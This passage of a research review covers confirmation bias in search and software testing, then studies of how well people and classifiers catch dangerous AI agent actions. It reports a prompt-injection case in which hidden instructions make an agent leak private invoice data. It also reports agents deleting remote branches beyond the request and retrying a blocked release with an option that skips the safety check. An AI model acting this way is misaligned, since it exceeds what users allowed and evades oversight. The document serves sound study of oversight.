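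Planted targets may also make people search better. Becker and colleagues tested this by asking 102 students to look for a T among L-like shapes. In the ordinary part of the experiment, 10% of 250 displays contained a T. In another part, half the students saw 50 extra displays scattered among the 250. All 50 contained a T, and the students learned after each one whether they had found it. The other students saw their 50 extra displays in one block halfway through, and half of those displays contained a T.

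Both arrangements helped students find more targets in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed at about 2% or below. The students also took longer to answer "absent", averaging 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76. With the scattered extra displays, 75 of 300 displays contained a target, so a student who could not tell the two kinds apart in advance would have been searching a set in which 25% of displays had a target, instead of 10%.

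In a second experiment, the students looked for either a T or an O, and the extra displays contained one letter more often than the other. They improved more at finding the more frequent letter. In an eye-tracking experiment, the extra displays directed people's attention to items that shared the features of the common test target. People did not inspect more items or change their decision criterion. A final experiment suggested that the extra targets helped because they made targets seem more common, and that the feedback was not essential.

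This limits how much planted faults can improve a search for something unexpected. Finding more planted guns may not make a screener better at finding an unfamiliar explosive. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, a block of test images improved the search for other guns and knives, which gives some reason for optimism. But as Becker and colleagues point out, those targets probably still shared many features with the test images.

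Planted targets can also have drawbacks. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased the detection of rare ones, and they also increased false alarms. In an experiment, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test images did not improve detection beyond what was possible when two people screened each image. An organisation with a second reviewer may gain as much by using that person as by planting faults.

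### From pictures to plans and code

The fault-tree experiments are closer to reviewing a plan than visual search is. A project's list of risks also has named entries and an unnamed remainder, and its readers may give that remainder too little weight. But people in the experiments estimated how often each cause occurred and did not decide whether anything could go ahead, so the results don't show how many would have approved a dangerous plan.

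The visual searchers knew what their target looked like, and any target present was on the screen. A fault in code may be a missing check, which leaves nothing to look at, or a line that looks correct, like the addition in Bentley's binary search. A higher quitting threshold helps a reviewer find such faults only if they use the extra time to consider other situations.

A person who spends an hour reviewing a design is unlikely to approve it by pressing a key too quickly, but someone who approves hundreds of short requests from a computer program is more like the students and may let a dangerous command through that way. Letting people reverse an approval could catch some of these slips, if the action has not already done its damage.

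Reviewers often don't find out what they have missed, and it is unclear how this affects them. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) compared searches in which 80% or 20% of displays contained a target. With feedback, people missed a larger share of targets and quit sooner when targets were rarer. Without feedback, prevalence did not reliably affect misses, and people raised more false alarms when targets were rarer. Cox suggests that they may have suspected they were missing some. Fleck and Mitroff also gave no feedback, yet their participants missed a far larger share of targets at 2% prevalence than at 50%. Perhaps 20% was not rare enough to have the same effect.

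The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss targets more often when targets are rare, went away when people only had to choose the item most like a target. It came back when they also had to decide whether that item was a target. Programmers have an advantage over luggage screeners because they can avoid this second judgment. If they suspect that an input will crash a program, they can run the program on it and see.

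## Do software testers look for failures or for confirmation?

A software tester has to think of an input before anyone can check whether it crashes the program. The best-known advice on how to do this comes from *The Art of Software Testing* (Myers, 2012), a textbook first published in 1979. Many programmers think of testing as a way to show that a program has no errors or works correctly. The book's section "The Psychology of Testing" (O'Reilly) calls such definitions upside-down and instead defines testing as "the process of executing a program with the intent of finding errors".

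Myers argues that people steer towards the goal they have set themselves. Testers who want to show that a program works tend, without noticing, to choose inputs that are unlikely to make it fail, while testers who assume that it contains errors choose inputs that are more likely to expose them. Myers adds that people do badly at tasks they know to be impossible, and testing cannot show that a large program has no errors. Looking for errors is a task they can do. If testing is defined as looking for errors, a test is successful when it makes the program fail.

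Expecting a target in every display made students search longer for it, much as Myers would predict. But telling people to refute their own ideas in the 2-4-6 task had mixed results, so a better definition of testing may not be enough to change what testers do.

Myers's more specific rules are meant to keep testers from missing failures. Testers should write down the correct output before they run a test, because otherwise they may accept a plausible wrong answer, a case of "the eye seeing what it wants to see". They should also check that the program does nothing it shouldn't. A payroll program that pays every employee correctly is still faulty if it also prints cheques for people who don't exist. And programmers should avoid testing their own programs. They don't really want to find errors, and if they misunderstood the task when writing the program, they will probably misunderstand it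 the same way when testing it.

### Four tests to one

In the early 1990s, researchers began to measure what testers do. *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 1993) reports that testers ran about four positive tests, meant to show that the program works, for every test that challenged it. In this research, a positive test uses an input the program should accept, and a negative test uses one it should reject. If a form asks for a whole number from 1 to 100, then 50 is a positive test, while 0, 250 and "fifty" are negative tests.

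This usage is narrower than Klayman and Ha's. A valid input can still make a program fail, but a tester who tries only valid inputs will not discover how the program handles invalid ones.

*Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments with testers of varying expertise. Most ran only positive tests, which check the functions that the specification said the software should have. More expert testers and those with a more complete specification did this less, but still did it. *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* (Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman, 1994) reports a study in which testers thought aloud, and concludes that the specification largely determines which hypotheses testers consider. Skilled computer scientists who had no specification invented one and still ran mostly positive tests.

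The effect of coming across an error is less clear. The 1993 review lists errors in the program among the things that may reduce the bias, but Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman found that errors sometimes increased it.

Running four positive tests for every negative one may be reasonable, since testers also have to make sure that a program does its ordinary job. Shifting toward negative tests would help only if they found more faults for the same effort. In an experiment in industry, Adnan Causevic and colleagues (2013) found that negative tests were more likely to detect a defect.

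Some evidence suggests that the habit also affects finished software. Çalıklı and Bener (2013), in *Influence of confirmation biases of developers on software quality*, gave developers at two companies the 2-4-6 task and questions based on the selection task. They used the results to predict which parts of five software projects contained defects. These predictions were as good as those based on measurements of the code or on records of how much it had changed. However, the developers' reasoning may not have caused the defects, because people who do badly on Wason's puzzles may also be weaker programmers in other ways.

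### Thirty minutes or an hour

Testers often blame a lack of time for not looking harder for failures. Salman (2019), in *The effects of confirmation bias and time pressure in software testing*, describes an experiment on this with 42 master's students at the University of Oulu in Finland. The students read the specification of MusicFone, a program that recommends musicians and helps users plan trips to their concerts, and designed tests on paper without running them. People had needed about 45 minutes in a trial run. Half of the students had 30 minutes and heard three reminders of the time remaining, while the others had an hour.

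The researchers called a test consistent if it checked something in the specification, including anything specified about invalid inputs, and inconsistent if it checked something the specification left out. For example, if a specification requires only that a phone number field accept digits, testing whether the field also accepts the plus sign needed for international numbers would be inconsistent.

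The students produced 371 usable tests, far more of which were consistent than inconsistent. Some students wrote no inconsistent tests, although their lecturers had taught them about such tests and encouraged them to think of some. The group with an hour wrote 23 more tests than the other group, but 21 of those were consistent, so the students used the extra time almost entirely to confirm more of what the specification said.

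To measure the bias of each student, the researchers drew up a list of 18 possible consistent tests and 50 possible inconsistent ones. If a student wrote *c* consistent and *i* inconsistent tests, the score was

*z* = *c*/18 − *i*/50

A score above zero means that the student covered a larger share of the consistent tests than of the inconsistent ones. All 42 students scored above zero, but this is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because even a student who wrote five tests of each kind would count as biased, with a score of 0.28 − 0.10 = 0.18. The average student wrote about nine tests, and at least seven of the nine would have to be inconsistent for the score to fall below zero. The raw counts are better evidence, and they also show a strong preference for consistent tests.

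Students under time pressure felt much more hurried but were no more biased. The average bias score was slightly higher in the group that had an hour. But with 21 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect.

Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, repeated the experiment three times, once within the original team and twice outside it. When they combined all four experiments, time pressure significantly increased confirmation bias. In the first experiment, the bias had been slightly lower under time pressure, so the three repetitions taken together must have shown an increase.

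Chance could explain part of the disagreement, since small experiments often miss a modest effect. The results also differed between sites, and none of the site differences the researchers examined explained why. Time pressure may also have had little effect at Oulu because the students there wrote so few inconsistent tests, even with an hour, that the number could hardly fall further. MusicFone was complicated and unfamiliar, and more than 80% of the students had less than six months' experience of testing, so an hour may have felt short too. The combined result is the better guide, but time pressure can't be the main cause of the bias, because the students who had an hour were also biased.

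Time pressure also has advantages. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019) describes an experiment by Mika Mäntylä and colleagues in which people reviewed requirements and wrote test cases. Those under pressure found significantly more defects per hour. They found somewhat fewer in total, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. Mäntylä and colleagues calculated that several hurried testers working separately could find 71% more defects than unhurried testers for the same total effort, though someone would then have to sort out the duplicate reports.

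### What testers believe about their own testing

Working testers do think that time pressure matters. In *What Leads to a Confirmatory or Disconfirmatory Behavior of Software Testers?*, Salman, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 testers and identified 20 influences on whether they try to confirm a specification or go beyond it. They said time pressure pushed them towards confirming, while experience and having other project members review their tests pushed them towards looking for failures. All the interviews concerned one setting with dedicated testing teams, so the results may not apply to developers who test their own code. The interviews also record what testers believe influences them, and such beliefs need checking, as the Oulu experiment shows. Earlier studies by Çalıklı and Bener found that years of experience in development or testing made no difference to confirmation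 bias, but skill in logical reasoning did.

Enoiu, Cusmaru and Malm, in *Unveiling Cognitive Biases in Software Testing*, surveyed 60 people who work in or around testing. Of these, 87% agreed that biases and preconceptions are a cause for concern in testing, but only 70% agreed that their own judgments were affected. The survey also asked what percentage of their tests were negative:

| Share of negative tests | Respondents |
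|---|---|
| Less than 5% | 12 |
| 5% to 25% | 23 |
| More than 25% | 17 |
| Don't know | 8 |

A ratio of four positive tests to one negative means that 20% of tests are negative, which falls within the most common answer. These are the respondents' own estimates, not counts of tests.

Testers can misjudge their own performance. In another experiment in Salman's thesis, 87 students tested software and assessed how well they had done. Time pressure affected their performance but not their assessments, so a manager would have learned little by asking them whether they had had enough time to do a good job.

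People also misjudge which methods work for them. Vegas, Riofrío and colleagues (2020), in *On (Mis)perceptions of testing effectiveness*, had students look for defects in programs using two techniques for choosing tests and a third technique, reading the code without running it. The students then said which technique they thought had been most effective, and the researchers compared their answers with the defects the students had found.

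Half the students were wrong about which of three testing techniques was most effective, according to *Study Finds Developers Misjudge Which Testing Techniques Actually Work*, which reprints the discussion from Vegas and colleagues' paper. Random guessing would be wrong about two thirds of the time, so the students' experience had helped them only a little. They did not consistently overrate any one technique. Vegas and colleagues estimate that a wrong choice reduced effectiveness by 25 to 31 percentage points, though the loss depends on which faults the software contains. When they repeated the study, the results suggested that students may have judged a technique by how well they thought they had applied it. But a tester can apply a technique perfectly and still find little if it is poorly suited to the faults in that program.

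### Giving each reader something to look for

If testers and reviewers overlook faults they have no reason to think of, giving them a specific kind of fault to find may help. Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili (1995) tried this with 48 graduate students in computer science. Teams of three searched for faults in the written requirements for two systems, a water-level monitor and a car's cruise control. The students read the documents individually, then met with their teams to combine what they had found.

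Some students read without guidance, and others used a general checklist. In the remaining teams, each member followed a "scenario", a set of questions designed to reveal one class of fault. One member looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

Readers with scenarios found roughly 35% more faults than the others. They were better at finding the class of fault they were looking for and no worse at finding other faults. The checklist, which was common in industry, was no better than having no guidance. The meetings didn't help either, because the new faults teams found there were offset by faults that individuals had found but the team did not report.

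Other researchers repeated the experiment with the same materials and got mixed results. Pierfrancesco Fusaro, Filippo Lanubile and Giuseppe Visaggio (1997) found no evidence that scenarios helped their students in Italy. Kristian Sandahl and colleagues (1998) found no significant advantage among 24 undergraduates in Sweden. But James Miller, Murray Wood and Marc Roper (1998) broadly confirmed the original result, and so did Porter and Votta (1998) when they replaced the students with 18 professional developers.

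Inexperience is one possible explanation. Sandahl and colleagues suggest that their undergraduates may have lacked the skill to detect faults with any method. Readers given a scenario know what to look for, but they must still recognise a fault when they see it. In the Swedish experiment, the detection rate also depended more on which document the students read than on how they read it, and Porter and colleagues thought their scenarios suited the faults in the water-level monitor better than those in the cruise control. Whoever writes the scenarios has to anticipate the kinds of fault that a document contains, and engineers have the same difficulty with the branches of a fault tree.

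The original experiment also changed several things at once, because scenarios gave readers a narrower target, a step-by-step procedure and a different job from their teammates. Different jobs alone could help a team by reducing how often two members find the same fault. They can't explain why individual readers got better at finding their own class of fault, but either the narrower target or the procedure could.

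Two people can help each other even without dividing the work. In *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* (1978), Myers compared seven methods of testing a small program, with 59 highly experienced professionals. The most effective methods used pairs who tested the program separately and then pooled their findings. If two testers each find 40% of the faults, independently of each other, together they find 1 − 0.6², or 64%. The gain is smaller when both overlook the same difficult faults. Myers also found very large differences between individuals, so a second tester offers some protection against a poor one.

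### Letting a machine choose the cases

A tester can also let a computer choose the inputs. In property-based testing, the tester states a property that the output should always have, and a tool generates inputs to look for one whose output lacks it. Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced the method in 2000 with a tool called QuickCheck.

Suppose a programmer sorts lists of numbers by first putting the numbers into a set, a data structure that stores only one copy of each value. The program turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, which is correct. But it turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and so loses a number. A programmer who has not thought about duplicates may try several lists without ever repeating a number. A property-based test would go like this:

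1. The tester states the property that the output must contain as many numbers as the input.
2. The tool generates random lists, sorts each with the program and compares the lengths. The empty list passes, and so do 7 and 3, −12, 40.
3. The tool generates 14, −3, 8, 14, 0, 27. The program returns −3, 0, 8, 14, 27, which is five numbers instead of six. This list is a counterexample.
4. The tool tries to make the counterexample smaller by deleting one number at a time and running the program again. If it deletes either 14, the remaining list passes, so it puts the number back. If it deletes −3, 8, 0 or 27, the list still fails, so it leaves the number out. The result is 14, 14.
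5. The tool tries simpler values. Changing only one of the numbers to 0 gives a list that passes, because the two numbers now differ. Changing both gives 0, 0, which fails, and the tool reports this list to the tester.

The fault is easy to see in a list of two equal numbers. The tester only had to think of a property that dropping duplicates would violate, not of duplicates themselves. Anyone can check the final report by sorting two zeros and counting the results.

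Whether the tool finds the fault depends on how it generates lists. If it draws ten numbers at random from 1 to 100, the chance that at least two are equal is about 37%, so it will probably find a failing list within a few attempts. If it draws them at random from all of the roughly 4.3 billion whole numbers in Java's standard integer format, the chance is about one in 95 million. Tools therefore usually favour small numbers. They also favour short lists, so they would be very unlikely to reveal the overflow in binary search.

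QuickCheck normally stops after 100 successful tests. By the rule of three, 100 tests without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3%, but only for inputs like those the tool generates.

The chosen properties can leave gaps, as any specification can. For example, a program that replaces every number with zero preserves the length and returns its output in ascending order. To rule it out, the tester has to add that each value must appear as often in the output as in the input. The kind of misunderstanding that Myers warned about can also leave a gap. A tester who wrongly believes that sorting should remove duplicates will not think of testing the length.

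Fuzzing needs even less from the tester. Barton Miller and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin reported in 1990 that random strings of characters had crashed or frozen at least a quarter of the standard programs they tested on each version of the Unix operating system. A fuzzer, the tool that produces such inputs, usually can't check whether an output is correct. It detects behavior that would be wrong in almost any program, such as a crash, a freeze or an attempt to use memory that is off limits to the program. Many modern fuzzers start from valid files, change them at random and keep the versions that cause new parts of the program to run, so that later changes can reach further into the code. A fuzzer can try millions of inputs that no tester would think of, but it would miss the fault in the sorting program, which returns a wrong answer without crashing.

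Language models can also choose test cases, but they may share the human preference for confirmation. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) adapted rule-discovery experiments from psychology and found that all 11 models it evaluated favoured confirming tests. Reducing this tendency helped the models discover more rules. Models trained to rely less on confirming tests continued to do so on a new kind of rule without further prompting, and became better at correcting their own mathematics. The experiments did not cover debugging. *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* (Salman, Waseem and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same bias in software tests designed by ChatGPT and proposed a system of several AI agents to counteract it.

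## How well do people catch dangerous actions when they approve an AI agent's work?

An AI agent is a language model with tools for acting on a computer, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Many agents display an approval prompt before an action that could do harm, and go ahead if the user clicks "yes". Sometimes users approve an action by not stopping it, as in an experiment in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), where people supervising an agent approved its actions by letting the playback continue.

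### What an approval prompt shows

An approval prompt usually shows only the next action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the prompt reveals that the file contains data the user wanted to keep private.

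Even a short, routine-looking command such as "python3 setup.py" can hide a dangerous action, because it runs whatever code setup.py contains. This example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of these incidents. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A few involved both.

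Other dangerous actions are visible to anyone who reads and understands the prompt. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, keeps a log of such incidents, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the log. In one, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on a program, and the agent tried to delete branches from the remote server. In another, a safety check stopped the agent from releasing new software, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check.

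### One dangerous command per session

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later study in which Anthropic measured how often people catch dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

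The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also ran the commands through the classifier behind "auto mode", a model that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. It blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that 800 commands were caught only by the classifier and six only by the testers. The other figures in the table are calculated from the totals.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
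|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier caught 937 commands and missed 116. The testers caught six of those 116, so adding their judgments to the classifier's would have raised the total to 943. They would have caught about 17 if they had been as good at catching the commands the classifier missed as the ones it caught, so the testers and the classifier apparently tended to overlook the same commands.

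Testers detected 13.6% of dangerous commands, so their approval is weak evidence that a command is safe. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous and neither the tester nor the classifier raises false alarms. A tester's approval then lowers the probability that a command is dangerous from 1% to 0.87%, while the classifier's approval lowers it to 0.11%.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

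### What the experiment leaves open

The testers may have been careless because they had nothing of their own to lose in a test environment, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful than usual, and it is hard to say which effect was larger. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. Without that figure, the catch rate is hard to interpret, because someone who rejected every command would catch all the dangerous ones.

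Anthropic published the results in its announcement that auto mode would become the default on several of its plans, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. The software developer Willison (2026) accepts that people who have to click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe. But he points out that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims about attacks that use hidden instructions.

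The classifier's miss rate depends on the test. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents attempted in real sessions at Anthropic. When it missed one, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. When Anthropic reported this figure, it said the classifier was arguably a step backwards for people who approve every action carefully. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice makes sense only if careful review catches far more than the testers did, and the experiment did not measure careful review.

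The study also had no group who knew that a prompt might be dangerous and had to find it. The results therefore show that people are poor at catching danger when they approve routine requests, but they don't show that people would do well if they searched for it. Expecting a target helped the students in the visual search experiment, but they knew what the target looked like.

### Why users reject plans more often than commands

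Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that users examine plans more closely and often click through permission prompts by reflex.

The percentages alone don't establish this. If no more than 3% of commands deserve rejection, a perfect reviewer would also approve at least 97%. A user can reject a plan because it is dangerous, because it solves the wrong problem, or because they have thought of something better.

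A survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such reasons are common. When asked why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Misunderstandings and poor approaches are easy to see in a plan, so users could reject many plans without being any better at noticing danger. To compare how well users notice danger in plans and in commands, researchers would have to plant dangerous steps in plans, as Anthropic did with commands.

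Many actions never reach a reviewer. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text instructions that control a computer directly.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

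In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said that they often approve at least one type of agent action without a close look. The figure was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approve without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. This association remained when the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, so it does not seem to arise only because heavy users hear about more incidents.

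### Judging an agent's finished answer

People also miss errors when their only task is to judge the agent's work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, searches the web and records its steps and screenshots.

In the first study, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it could not find. Only three participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

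The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different questions, so the questions may account for some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show sensible steps without revealing that the agent carried one out badly.

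For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked the requirements and assumptions to the full record. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard one. Half the answers were wrong. The effect size *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

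| Measure | Standard | New | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when they found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

People found errors faster with the new interface, but it hardly changed their accuracy and made them more confident when they missed an error. All three estimates are uncertain because there were so few participants, and the intervals for accuracy and time are consistent with no effect.

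Accuracy rose by two judgments out of 48 with the new interface. Judging from the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and the two extra correct judgments came from rejecting fewer right answers. The new interface therefore helped people find the same number of errors sooner.

The green ticks beside the requirements may have caused the extra confidence. The researchers added the ticks by hand, based on what the agent said it had done, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a tick.

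### Faults that pass the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded what people do between receiving an agent's code and accepting it. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python programming skills each completed six tasks in two rounds of three. In each task, a coding agent wrote a function, and participants could read it, change it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. They could submit the function only once it had passed automatic checks. They were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

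In each round, the agent's first version was correct in one task. In another, it had a fault that made the checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the third, it had a silent defect, which the checks did not detect. For example, one program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's total charges, but it ignored the refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance instead of zero.

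Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required checks. In 23 cases this was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its work. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task, and 35 of these checks produced evidence that exposed the defect. Participants recognised what the evidence meant in 30 of the 35. As in the experiments on reasoning, they had more trouble producing a counterexample than recognising one.

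Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more alert, but that the effect fades after a single success. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, and one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The researchers call the evidence suggestive because only six people had the correct task in between.

Another comparison gives more reason for caution. Participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects they met before that round's visible failure, and the 50% they fixed straight after a failure is not reliably higher. Most of the contrast comes from the very low figure for the six people, and it would be odd if a failure followed by a success left people much less alert than no failure at all. The researchers adjusted for task difficulty and still found a difference, but with 11 cases it could reflect who those six people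 were.

### Is it habit?

The usual explanation for careless approvals is approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention after approving many harmless requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They warn that a user who keeps approving a certain kind of action may be doing so out of fatigue rather than a settled preference.

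The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits this explanation. But even if testers had always done as well as they did early in a session, they would have missed 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue that builds up during a session can account for only a small part of the misses. Some testers may have arrived with a habit of clicking "yes", which the experiment could not detect.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found much better results with fewer prompts. The participants, who did not work in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. The prompts described every action in plain language. The 34 participants who judged the actions one at a time blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the tasks and only about 6% of those that the tasks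 required.

Participants blocked some actions much more often than others. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few people would mind. Only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. About a third let it read their private messages or permanently delete an old work timesheet.

Another 44 people supervised the same day of work, but a model approved eight harmless actions for them. They saw only ten prompts, including all seven for actions that went too far, yet they blocked slightly fewer of these actions (53.9%) than the people who saw all 18 prompts. Removing harmless prompts didn't help here, but it might still help a developer who sees hundreds, since 18 may be too few to tire anyone.

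### Missing information and missing knowledge

People can't object to a danger that the prompt doesn't show. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests from an agent. Half the requests broke the user's instructions, and many of these violations could be recognized only from the agent's earlier steps, as with the invoice file. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

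| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, original instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence summarised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Participants approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information, and rejected only a few more harmless ones. It is uncertain whether the summary helped more than the full log, since after adjustment its rate of unsafe approvals could have been anywhere from 20 points lower to 4 points higher. People who saw the full log had all the facts and still approved about a third of the unsafe requests, so missing information explains only some of the mistakes. It probably explains even less in Anthropic's experiment,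 where the danger was in the command itself.

A reviewer has to understand a command to see that it is dangerous. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend was statistically reliable. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so using agents often apparently doesn't teach people to check them. Some of Anthropic's testers may also have read the dangerous command without understanding it, but Anthropic does not break down their results by skill.

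### Trust and the expectation of error

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and examine it too little. In an experiment in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of 303 people noticed that an attacker had turned their agent against them. This may be because people who have delegated a task think about whether it is done instead of whether it is safe. People can also put too much trust in the checks around an agent. Dhanorkar (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did the same, although the instructions had warned them not to.

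It is hard to tell whether people miss dangerous actions because they trust the agent or because such actions are rare. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, but someone who has seen an agent behave well dozens of times also has good reason to expect it to do so again. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command per session and caught 13.6% of them. When half the requests were unsafe, Hossain and colleagues' participants caught 45% with the most basic prompt. That difference is consistent with an effect of rarity, but the two experiments also differed in participants, tasks and kind of danger. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because people who knew they were judging answers still missed 11 of 24 wrong ones with either version of Magentic-UI's interface, even though half the answers were wrong.

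Learning that they had missed something may have helped the programmers. After the first round, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results for their three solutions. Participants then fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first, though practice may account for some of the improvement. They went beyond the required checks about as often as before, in 91% of cases, but more of those checks exposed the defect, and participants more often understood what they saw. One participant said that failing a task they had thought was correct suggested "there might be a trap in the questions".

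## Does pointing people to specific flaws improve their judgment of AI output?

The programmers who checked an agent's code found it harder to produce evidence of a hidden defect than to recognise it. A second AI model can help by reading the first model's output and naming a possible fault. The person then has to judge only one claim about one line, which they may be able to do even if they could not judge the whole answer.

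### Checking one claimed flaw

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT had to write a Python function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called /safedir. The function checked whether the file's full path started with the name of that folder. CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to criticise code, commented that this check was insecure because users could get round it "by naming directories similarly".

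A reviewer who knows little about security can test this comment:

1. Invent a folder outside /safedir whose name begins the same way, such as /safedir-private.
2. Take a file in that folder, such as /safedir-private/passwords.txt.
3. Compare the first eight characters of the path with "/safedir". They match.
4. Conclude that the function opens a file it should refuse, and run it to make sure.

The path is a counterexample to the claim that the function never opens a file outside the folder. If CriticGPT's comment had been wrong, the reviewer would have found out just as quickly, but would have learned nothing about the rest of the code. The comment also mentions a second weakness, links inside the folder that lead to files elsewhere. Its suggested fix, comparing whole folder names, blocks paths like this one but not those links, so a correct criticism can come with an incomplete fix.

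Criticism can also help people judge ordinary text. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) includes an example where the task is to summarise the setting of a story about a quiet king. The summary describes a medieval kingdom, and the criticism is that it should mention that the setting is a video game. A reader can confirm this from the name "Minecraft Steve" at the end of the story.

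### Early experiments with AI critics

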